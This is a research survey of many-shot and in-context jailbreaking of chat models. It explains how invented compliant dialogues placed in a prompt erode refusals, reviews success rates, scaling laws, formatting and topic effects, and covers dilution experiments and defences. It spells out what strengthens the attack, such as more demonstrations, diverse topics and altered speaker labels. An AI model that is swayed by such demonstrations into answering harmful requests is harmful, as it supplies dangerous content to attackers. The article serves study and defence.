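# Many-shot and in-context jailbreaking of language models: mechanisms, ordering effects and defences

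## What jailbreaking by demonstration is

Jailbreaking by demonstration is a method of making a language model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker writes a series of dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, adds a new harmful request at the end, and submits everything as one input. If the attack works, the model answers the new request as the invented assistant would. Each invented request with its answer is a demonstration, or shot, and the final request is the target request. Researchers call the attack few-shot jailbreaking when it uses a handful of demonstrations and many-shot jailbreaking when it uses tens to hundreds. The attack does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

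### How a chat model receives text

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which OpenAI's public guidelines for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), define as small units such as a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The context window is all the text the model can draw on while generating a reply, including the reply itself. Its limit is 1 million tokens on current Claude models, and the standing instructions, every earlier message, documents and tool results count towards it, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*.

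A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, in which special tokens mark where each message starts and which role it belongs to. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, describe three roles that almost all chat models share. System text holds instructions from whoever runs the application, which the model obeys in the training conversations. User text comes from outside and may contain typing errors, rudeness or harmful requests. Assistant text is the model's side of the conversation, and in training it usually consists of the model's own output, which follows the user's instructions within limits on harmful content. A transcript whose assistant turns ignore those limits is therefore unlike most of the chat-formatted text in a model's training.

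Anyone with access to the programming interface (API) can supply such a transcript, because the role markers do not prove who wrote the words. Claude's API keeps no memory between requests by default, so a developer's software sends the full conversation each time, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. OpenAI also lets developers send assistant messages that the model never generated. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as resuming a conversation from another system or showing the model the format they want. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept a half-written assistant message at the end of the input for the model to continue, but they still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the history.

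Consumer chat applications are more restrictive. Anil, Durmus and colleagues noted in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that the plain form of the attack needed API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a false history. An attacker can still write out the dialogue in a single user message, using ordinary labels in place of the special tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery tested that variant too.

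Under the *Model Spec*, invented assistant turns should have no force. The document ranks sources of instructions by authority and puts assistant messages in the lowest class, which has none. It also tells the model not to let its own previous messages change how it interprets higher-ranking principles. But the document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match it.

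### Where models learn to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Two shorter phases follow, one on selected high-quality data and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been systematically trained to recognize when to decline a request.

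Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the data are now prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts the model towards the better one. The common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs directly, without the separate reward model that older methods needed (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training reinforces those that receive a high reward. For Olmo 3, the reward comes largely from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

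Models can be trained to refuse at any of these later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces an Olmo 3 data table in which CoCoNot, one of several safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 examples for supervised fine-tuning and another 2,203 for DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a simple way to build preference pairs for safety. The researchers sampled three answers to each harmful prompt, kept the prompts that produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, and labelled the refusal as the better answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on harmful prompts for which its eight sampled answers were neither all safe nor all unsafe, since the training requires some answers to be better than others. The team measured safety and refusal rate separately; a model that refused everything would score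 perfectly on safety but be useless.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues report a safety score of 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 at the end of training. By that measure, the model had learned to refuse harmful requests by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made it slightly less safe. However, the score is a poor predictor of how the model behaves after a series of demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that the same model complied with harmful requests more often when a larger share of the preceding demonstrations were harmful.

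### In-context learning and its misuse

The attack relies on in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "sea, *mer*; bread, *pain*; house", a capable model continues with *maison*, although nobody told it to translate into French. Ackerman and Panickssery trace the first demonstration of this ability to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and note that it also improves performance on summarisation, arithmetic and many made-up tasks. Users depend on it to show a model what they want when a description would be clumsy.

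Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write a prompt with examples as the sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x, where each x is an input, each y is its answer, and the last x is still to be answered. The same formula describes the attack, except that the inputs are harmful requests instead of English words to translate, and the answers comply. The translation pairs all belong to one task, whereas the harmful demonstrations share the assistant's compliance but can concern unrelated subjects, and the target request can concern yet another. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the demonstrations as acting on a model's general level of safety, rather than teaching it a particular skill as ordinary examples would.

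Other jailbreaks use different methods. A role-play prompt tells the model to act as a character without restrictions, or sets the harmful request in a fictional scene, whereas a demonstration attack can use examples alone, without such instructions. An optimised suffix is a string of characters, found by a search algorithm, that the attacker appends to the request. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), computes gradients through the model and so requires access to its weights. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter for improbable text can easily catch the resulting suffix. Such a filter would let demonstrations through because they are ordinary prose.

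Gradual escalation is easy to confuse with many-shot jailbreaking because both involve a long conversation. In escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless request and builds on each of the model's replies to ask for something slightly worse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the model wrote none of the earlier replies, and the attacker sends the whole history at once. In both cases the attacker is the person sending the prompt, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model processes for a user, who is among the victims.

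### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

Anil and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Rao and others with proposing few-shot jailbreaking, and the paper by Wei and colleagues with studying it. Wei's group, at Peking University and MIT, first posted their work in October 2023 and later revised it. They named the method the in-context attack and paired it with a defence that places demonstrations of refusal in the prompt. They took 20 of the roughly 500 harmful requests in AdvBench, produced compliant answers to them, and used the pairs as demonstrations against three open models of about 7 billion parameters and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives their reported attack success rates on AdvBench. A dash means that they gave no result; for the open models, this was because the demonstrations no longer fitted into the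 context window.

| Demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama-2 | QWen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

Ten demonstrations raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87% on AdvBench. The GPT-4 results are arguably more instructive, since five demonstrations had almost no effect but fifteen succeeded about four times in five. On HarmBench, which has a different set of harmful requests and its own judge, ten demonstrations had a smaller effect on Vicuna, raising the rate from 19% to 60%. Some of that gap may exist because the demonstrations came from AdvBench and so resembled its targets more closely.

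The open models in these tests had context windows of 4,096 tokens, which fit at most fifteen demonstrations, or ten for Llama-2 because of its long system message. Anil and colleagues report that the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over the course of 2023, or from the length of a long essay to that of several novels. This made room for hundreds of examples in an attack that grew stronger with each one added.

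Anil and colleagues, a group centred on Anthropic, tested the effect of using the space in long context windows for many demonstrations. Anthropic announced the work on 2 April 2024 in the post *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which reports tests with up to 256 demonstrations and says the company had briefed other developers in advance. On Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect on the tasks tested, but 256 worked consistently, and the effect grew with the number of demonstrations according to a power law. The attack also succeeded against GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

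All of these figures come from 2023 models that their developers have since replaced several times, so the percentages are not good estimates for a model of late 2026. Newer models also differ a good deal from one another. Dai and Patel gave four of them contexts of 4 to 128 demonstrations. Compliance stayed low throughout in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B it generally rose with the share of demonstrations that were harmful.

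### Three measures of success

Researchers measure the attack in several ways. The compliance rate is the share of harmful target requests that the model does not refuse. Dai and Patel calculated it over 2,808 trials, using the classifier model WildGuard to detect refusals. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a judge finds the output harmful. The judge may be a person, a language model or a crude list of phrases. For AdvBench, Wei and colleagues used both a search for stock refusal phrases and a judging model, and had people decide the cases where the two gave different results.

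A response that does not refuse can still be harmless because it is vague, wrong or off topic. Such a response raises the compliance rate but should not count as a successful attack. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes altered models whose responses only appear to fulfil requests well beyond their ability. *WildGuard* (2024) therefore assesses harmfulness and refusal separately. Published results are not always labelled with this distinction in mind. Anil and colleagues plot a percentage of harmful responses but measure it with a refusal classifier, so it is closer to a compliance rate.

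The third measure, negative log-likelihood, requires no generated response. The researcher takes a harmful answer a* written beforehand to the target request q* and computes the probability that the model gives to exactly that answer after n demonstrations:

NLL = −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

Anil and colleagues average the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer over many target requests and many draws of demonstrations. Lower values mean that the harmful answer is more likely. The measure can show changes in the probability of rare answers that sampling would miss. If added demonstrations raise the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test with 200 sampled responses will probably find none before or after, but the negative log-likelihood falls by 4.6 (in natural logarithms).

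A low value does not mean that the model will produce the answer, though. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the chance of sampling the whole answer word for word is only about 1 in 38,000. The model might give the same harmful content in other words, which the measure does not capture, or it might open with a refusal and never reach the harmful content. Ackerman and Panickssery found such a case with Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful questions, using dialogues with made-up role labels. The negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers kept falling as demonstrations were added, but at 48 demonstrations the judges still rated essentially all of the model's actual responses appropriate.

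## Experiments on the number of demonstrations

Anil and colleagues ran the first experiments with hundreds of demonstrations, and later work mostly repeats or disputes theirs. They attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. Because these models are obsolete, the attack's success rates matter less today than how fast a model's resistance falls as demonstrations are added, and whether it stops falling.

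### Three kinds of test

The team produced the demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the pairs of requests and answers before assembling each prompt.

The first test used malicious requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The helpful-only model wrote these too, about 2,500 per category, and the team checked 200 from each by hand. The second test used yes/no questions about personality, typically about whether the model agrees with some statement. The harmful answer is the one a psychopathic or narcissistic person would give. The third test started from 568 harmless questions written by people. In the demonstrations the assistant insulted the user, and the attack succeeded if the model did the same. The model had no reason to refuse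 these questions, so the test measures how easily demonstrations override trained politeness.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The team compared the five models on the personality questions, where about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all of them adopt the harmful behaviour. This is only indirect evidence that the models would comply with harmful requests, because answering "yes" to a disturbing statement does not provide dangerous information. For GPT-4, the AdvBench results of Wei and colleagues are more direct evidence.

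### Success rates on Claude 2.0

For the malicious requests, Anil and colleagues report the following percentages of harmful responses from Claude 2.0.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
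| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With up to eight demonstrations, the attack almost never worked. The percentages are all multiples of 1/256, which implies 256 attempts per cell, so the 1.2% for deception is three responses. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the team saw no plateau. Success rates in three of the categories were clearly still climbing, rising by ten points or more between 128 and 205 demonstrations. The rate for discrimination rose by only three points, or eight responses out of 256, which could be the start of a plateau or noise.

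The paper's claim that 256 demonstrations work consistently is fair for the personality questions and the insults, but at 205 demonstrations Claude 2.0 still refused about 60% of the violent or hateful requests. Only about eight demonstrations were needed for Claude 2.0 to insult the user half the time, and 256 brought the rate above 90%.

Because these rates come from a refusal classifier, they may overstate how often the attack produced harmful content. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same requests gave a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers. Anil and colleagues used a better classifier than a phrase search. They prompted Claude 2.0 itself with about a dozen labelled examples, and it correctly classified about 98% of 2,000 human-labelled responses.

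As a second check, a separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4 judged whether each response carried out the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted to. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0. The best of several other attacks that HarmBench's developers had tried on the same model, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, had reached 2%. The 31% is near the bottom of the range in the table for 128 demonstrations (29% to 64%). A stricter judge would be expected to lower the figure, but the requests also differed.

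### The power law

To track the attack even where it rarely succeeds, Anil and colleagues fitted a formula to the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood. On the right, C sets the starting level of resistance. If K is zero, C is the negative log-likelihood after one demonstration. The exponent α sets how quickly further demonstrations reduce that resistance. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), which is about 0.71 when α = 0.5. K is the part that remains however many demonstrations the attacker adds.

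With K = 0, taking logarithms gives

log NLL = log C − α·log n

so the results fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line has slope −α, and its height at n = 1 is log C, the intercept. A positive K makes the line bend and level off. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the model's resistance with no demonstrations at all, which is a little loose, because the formula gives infinity at n = 0.

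The three constants affect an attacker differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the attack counts as successful once the negative log-likelihood falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the harmful answer. When K = 0, solving C·n^(−α) = 1 gives n = C^(1/α).

| C | α | K | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
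| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 or more | no number is enough |

If C doubles, the attack must be four times as long to succeed, and if α halves, it must be a hundred times as long. If K is at or above the threshold, the attack never succeeds. Anil and colleagues therefore judged defences by whether they reduce α or raise K, and found that the safety training they tried mostly changed the intercept, which depends on C.

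A higher C is still useful when the context window is limited. The longest prompts in these experiments held 205 demonstrations in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. At that length, 400 demonstrations take up about 136,000 tokens and fit easily into a window of 1 million, but 10,000 would need 3.4 million. Raising C from 10 to 100 would also raise the number of demonstrations needed to 10,000. This protection disappears if windows grow or if the attacker finds another way to lower C.

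The law also explains how an attack can seem to fail at 5 demonstrations and work at 256 without any sudden change in between. With C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the harmful answer is about 1% after 5 demonstrations, 4% after 10, 37% after 100 and 54% after 256. The negative log-likelihood falls steadily, but someone who counted successes after testing only a few demonstrations would see almost none.

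A threshold of 1 makes sense for a fixed short answer such as "yes", where a high K rules out success. For longer answers, the team summed the negative log-likelihood of every token, and their plotted values for malicious requests lie roughly between 400 and 560. Claude 2.0 still complied with 14% to 37% of these requests after 64 demonstrations, because it could word harmful answers differently. Even a model that always complied would spread its probability over many possible wordings, so K would stay large without ruling out success.

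### Model size, format and topic

Anil and colleagues also varied the model and the prompt to see which constants changed. To test the effect of model size, they attacked several models from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations and had larger exponents. In-context learning generally improves with scale, which here also helped the attacker.

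An appendix complicates this result. On an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the team fitted a joint law for the number of demonstrations n and the number of parameters N:

NLL = Cₙ·(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

In this formula, model size changes only the second term, the floor, and the speed of learning is the same for every size. The formula fitted the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not those on the psychopathy questions.

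The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a lower floor can look like faster learning. With C = 10 and α = 0.5 as before, the negative log-likelihood falls from 10 to 1 between 1 and 100 demonstrations if K = 0, but from 15 to 6 if K = 5. A straight line through the second pair of points on logarithmic axes has a slope of only −0.2, although α is still 0.5. If large models have lower floors, a fit that ignores the floor will therefore give them larger exponents. But the joint law failed on the psychopathy questions, so model size may really affect the speed of learning there.

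To test the effect of format, the team changed the speaker labels in the insult test. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The intercept moved substantially, but the slope hardly changed. If anything, the altered prompts worked better, perhaps because they looked less like the conversations used in safety training. A developer would gain little by blocking the standard labels, because adding demonstrations would still strengthen the attack at about the same rate.

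Ackerman and Panickssery, however, found that randomly chosen made-up labels significantly flattened the slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful questions. On the insults, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of label. The two studies therefore agree on insults, the one test they share, and the disagreement concerns harmful questions, for which Anil and colleagues report no format test. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble understanding the unfamiliar labels. If so, the protection would be weaker in a larger model.

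The topic experiment tested whether the demonstrations have to resemble the target. This matters because an attacker who wants dangerous information usually does not have it, and so cannot write demonstrations that contain it. When the targets came from the deception category, demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. When the team repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, leaving that category out of the demonstrations usually weakened the attack, but its success still rose with the number of demonstrations.

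Anil and colleagues concluded that only diverse demonstrations transfer to new topics. There is less evidence that narrow ones fail to transfer, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics over single ones. They suggest that the results may differ because their demonstrations came mostly from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones with an unaligned model.

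### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on tasks unrelated to safety. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six question-answering datasets covering logic, common sense, trivia and similar subjects. The negative log-likelihood of the target answer followed a power law in each dataset. The four categories of malicious requests also had similar exponents despite their different content.

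They took the similarity of the curves as some evidence that jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, and also showed that a simplified model of an attention head produces a power law. If the mechanism is shared, suppressing the attack may damage an ability that users depend on. The hypothesis is plausible, and the attack does have the same structure as a translation prompt, but the similar curves support it only weakly.

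Power laws also appear where no in-context learning occurs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses two earlier studies, one on mathematical problems and one on jailbreaks, in which a model attempted the same task many times. The attempts were independent, so the model could not learn from one to the next. The negative logarithm of the average success rate nevertheless fell as a power law in the number of attempts. Averaging alone can turn exponential declines for individual requests into a power law if the rates of decline differ widely enough. Anil and colleagues also averaged over many requests, so their curve need not describe what happens on any single one.

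The two abilities can be separated even if they share a mechanism. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned their model against the attack. This flattened the curve for harmful answers, but the model learned an unrelated number task from examples as well as before.

### Other formulas for the same data

The simple power law has an obvious fault at small n, where it heads towards infinity. Anil and colleagues proposed a bounded version:

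NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

With no demonstrations, this formula gives C + K. The extra constant n_c is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the decline gets under way, and far above it the curve behaves like the ordinary law. With n_c = 8 and α = 0.5, for example, 8 demonstrations reduce the first term by 29%, and 24 reduce it by half. This version fit the psychopathy results well even for small n, although the team admitted that the good fit might be due only to the extra constant.

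In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared both versions with an S-shaped logistic curve and a formula derived from Bayes' rule, in which each example shifts the model's estimate of which task it faces. They fitted all four to small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences, and to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests on the seven models included personality questions and a jailbreaking set made from HarmBench. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better.

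| Formula | Artificial data, all points | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | Seven released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

All four formulas fit known points about equally well. The bounded version was the worst at predicting new points, with almost twice the error of the simple law, as would be expected if its extra constant partly fits noise. On the released models, most of the differences were not statistically significant. The power law therefore describes the data adequately, but these data give no reason to prefer it to the others. However, Arora and colleagues measured errors in probability, whereas Anil and colleagues fitted the negative log-likelihood, which gives more weight to rare answers.

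Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repeated the personality test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations. The probability of the harmful answer rose slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, and then levelled off. In their formula for this curve, the log-odds of the behaviour grow in proportion to n^(1−α), where n is the number of demonstrations, so each new demonstration raises the log-odds by less than the one before. Across five personality traits, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results, including runs in which the researchers altered the model's internal activations.

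This formula also contains a power of n, but it makes the negative log-likelihood shrink almost exponentially in n^(1−α) as n grows, much faster than Anil and colleagues' formula does. The two formulas can give similar values up to 128 demonstrations and then very different forecasts for 10,000.

It is hard to choose between such formulas mainly because the measurements cover too narrow a range. Anil and colleagues say in their abstract that the power law extends to "hundreds of shots", but their plotted likelihoods for malicious requests stop short of 128. Suppose that a negative log-likelihood falls from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 demonstrations. A law with α = 0.08 and K = 0 fits both points, as does one with α = 0.35 and K = 350. At 8 demonstrations, halfway between the points on a logarithmic axis, the two laws differ by only about 20. At 4,096 demonstrations, the first gives 286 and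 the second gives 362, which is already close to its lower limit of 350.

Anil and colleagues published no error bars. They argued that a fixed computing budget was better spent on showing the trend in several datasets than on measuring it precisely in one. They reused largely the same requests and answers at different values of n, which makes the comparison between lengths more reliable but makes the curves look smoother than independent samples would. Outsiders cannot rerun most of the work because the code, the data and many of the models are proprietary.

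### Likelihood and actual output

A falling negative log-likelihood is a useful warning only if harmful output eventually follows. When Kim and colleagues added demonstrations to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-likelihood fell steadily, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They noted that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as a context gets longer anyway, and used success rates for all their main experiments.

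Ackerman and Panickssery attacked the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found many harmful responses. They replicated the power law up to 48 demonstrations and also had two language models judge the actual responses. The table shows the share of responses that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated inappropriate when the demonstrations used the model's standard role markers. Each cell is based on 100 responses. The other judge gave similar results.

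| Test set | No demonstrations | 4 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 5% | 4% | 44% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 1% | 3% | 21% (at 28) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% |

The pattern resembles the one on Claude 2.0. Insults appear after a few demonstrations, while harmful answers need dozens.

The conflict with Kim and colleagues' results may come from the format of their prompts, which marked the speakers with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:". With made-up labels, Ackerman and Panickssery's model also produced almost no harmful output on any of the three sets of harmful questions. Kim and colleagues also removed every target a model would already answer without demonstrations, which left 50 clearly harmful ones. Neither group tested whether these differences explain the gap.

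Models with the same slope can thus behave very differently, depending on the starting level. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to connect the two by finding the likelihood at which jailbroken responses began to appear on their first set of harmful questions. From this they projected that their fine-tuned model would start producing such responses at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. They could not check the projection because a prompt of that length was four times the context window they worked with.

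### Results on newer models

Dai and Patel most recently compared models at different numbers of demonstrations. They placed the demonstrations in earlier turns of the conversation, shortened each to 2,000 characters, and drew 1,404 harmful targets from three public benchmarks. Three of their four models were susceptible, so the attack still works on some open models from 2025 and 2026. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, and they hypothesize that its safety training may have included many-shot attacks.

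They recorded refusals rather than likelihoods, so their results do not test the power law itself. In one analysis they also assumed another relationship, in which the log-odds of compliance rise in proportion to the logarithm of one plus the number of harmful demonstrations. The most direct evidence against a steady rise comes from Kim and colleagues, who saw success rates on Llama and Qwen models fall and then recover as the context grew to 128,000 tokens.

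The result for GPT-OSS-20B is encouraging but hard to extrapolate. The compliance rate could be low and flat because the demonstrations have no effect on the model (α near zero), in which case it would stay safe with any number of them. It could also be that the model starts out so resistant that 128 demonstrations are too few to matter, and it might comply after a thousand. Compliance rates cannot distinguish these explanations, but because the weights are public, anyone could measure whether harmful answers are already becoming more likely as demonstrations are added.

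## Experiments on what the demonstrations contain

A context full of compliant dialogues differs from an empty one in several ways that could each weaken a model's refusals: the assistant always complies, the requests are harmful, the answers share a format, the assistant seems to have an unscrupulous character, and the text is long. An experiment that only adds harmful demonstrations cannot separate their effects, because they all increase together.

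A filter that detects harmful requests in the context could stop the attack if those requests make it work, but it would miss most of the problem if any long text has the same effect.

### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel separated some of these features by mixing N_h harmful compliance demonstrations, in which the assistant answers a harmful request, with N_b benign compliance demonstrations, in which it answers a harmless one. They compared three hypotheses about what determines compliance with the target request.

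Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns a general rule that the assistant complies, so only the sum N_h + N_b matters. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only N_h matters, because a safety-trained model already answers harmless requests and benign demonstrations add no information. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, but benign and harmful demonstrations have different effects. A benign demonstration may raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

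| Hypothesis | Total fixed, larger harmful share | Harmful number fixed, more benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | no change | compliance rises |
| Harmful count | compliance rises | no change |
| Joint count, amplification | compliance rises if harmful ones weigh more | compliance rises |
| Joint count, dilution | compliance rises | compliance falls |

The harmful requests in the demonstrations came from RedTeam-2K, a public collection. GPT-OSS-120B removed those that were not explicitly harmful, which left 1,492. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals disabled wrote the answers to both the harmful and the benign requests, so the two kinds of demonstration should not differ much in writing style. The experiments ran each of the 1,404 target requests twice, with a new random draw of demonstrations each time. The benign demonstrations came first and the harmful ones last,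 next to the target request, except in the tests of order.

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total number of demonstrations at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and raising the harmful share from zero to 100% in steps of a quarter. Compliance rose with the harmful share in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. For each of these, a chi-squared test, which checks whether several groups could have the same underlying rate, rejected the hypothesis at every total. With 64 demonstrations, for example, Llama complied with about 23% of the target requests when a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, 41% when half were and 51% when three quarters were.

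The subject of the benign demonstrations made little difference. Dai and Patel repeated the test with general conversation, with harmless requests that sound unsafe, and with harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, and the trend was the same in the three susceptible models. These models seem to respond to whether the demonstrated request is actually harmful, since neither a dangerous-sounding topic nor similar wording had the same effect.

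The evidence against the total-count hypothesis is weaker for the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for this model too, because its compliance varied significantly with the harmful share at four of the six totals when the benign demonstrations were general conversation. With the rewritten requests, compliance did not vary significantly at any total. The rewrites match the harmful demonstrations most closely in form and length, so the variation with general conversation may reflect differences in length or style.

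### Dilution and amplification

When the total is fixed, every added harmful demonstration replaces a benign one, and the rise in compliance could come from either change. Dai and Patel therefore held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones. They summarised the results with a logistic regression:

logit P = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, and logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). The coefficient β₂ describes the effect of benign demonstrations when the number of harmful ones is held fixed. It is zero under the harmful-count hypothesis, positive under amplification and negative under dilution.

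For Llama-3.1-8B, β₂ is −0.178. Assuming natural logarithms, 32 benign demonstrations change the log-odds by −0.178 × ln 33, or about −0.62, which multiplies the odds of compliance by 0.54. A compliance rate of 50% would fall to 35%. Because of the logarithm, each additional benign demonstration has a smaller effect. A total of 128 multiplies the odds by 0.42. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

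| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds multiplied by, with 32 benign demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 | dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 | dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 | not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 | slight amplification |

The result for OLMo is compatible with the harmful-count hypothesis. Its p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.01 for the factor in the table, so any effect is probably small. An earlier training stage of the model did show amplification. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B would raise a compliance rate from 10.3% to only 11.4%. Dai and Patel suspect that this model's safety training included many-shot attacks. If so, it may have left out mixed contexts, which could explain the amplification. Another possible cause is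 that adding benign demonstrations made the prompts longer.

The p-values need some caution because each regression treats about 42,000 responses as independent, although they come from the same 1,404 requests, each used about 30 times. Models answer some requests more readily than others, but every request appears in every condition, so this difference largely cancels out of the comparison, and ignoring the pairing makes the p-values too large. If benign demonstrations affect some requests much more than others, however, the p-values are too small. The dilution in Llama and Gemma, with p-values below 10⁻¹²⁰, would remain significant after any reasonable correction, but the amplification in GPT-OSS-20B, with a p-value of 0.011, might not.

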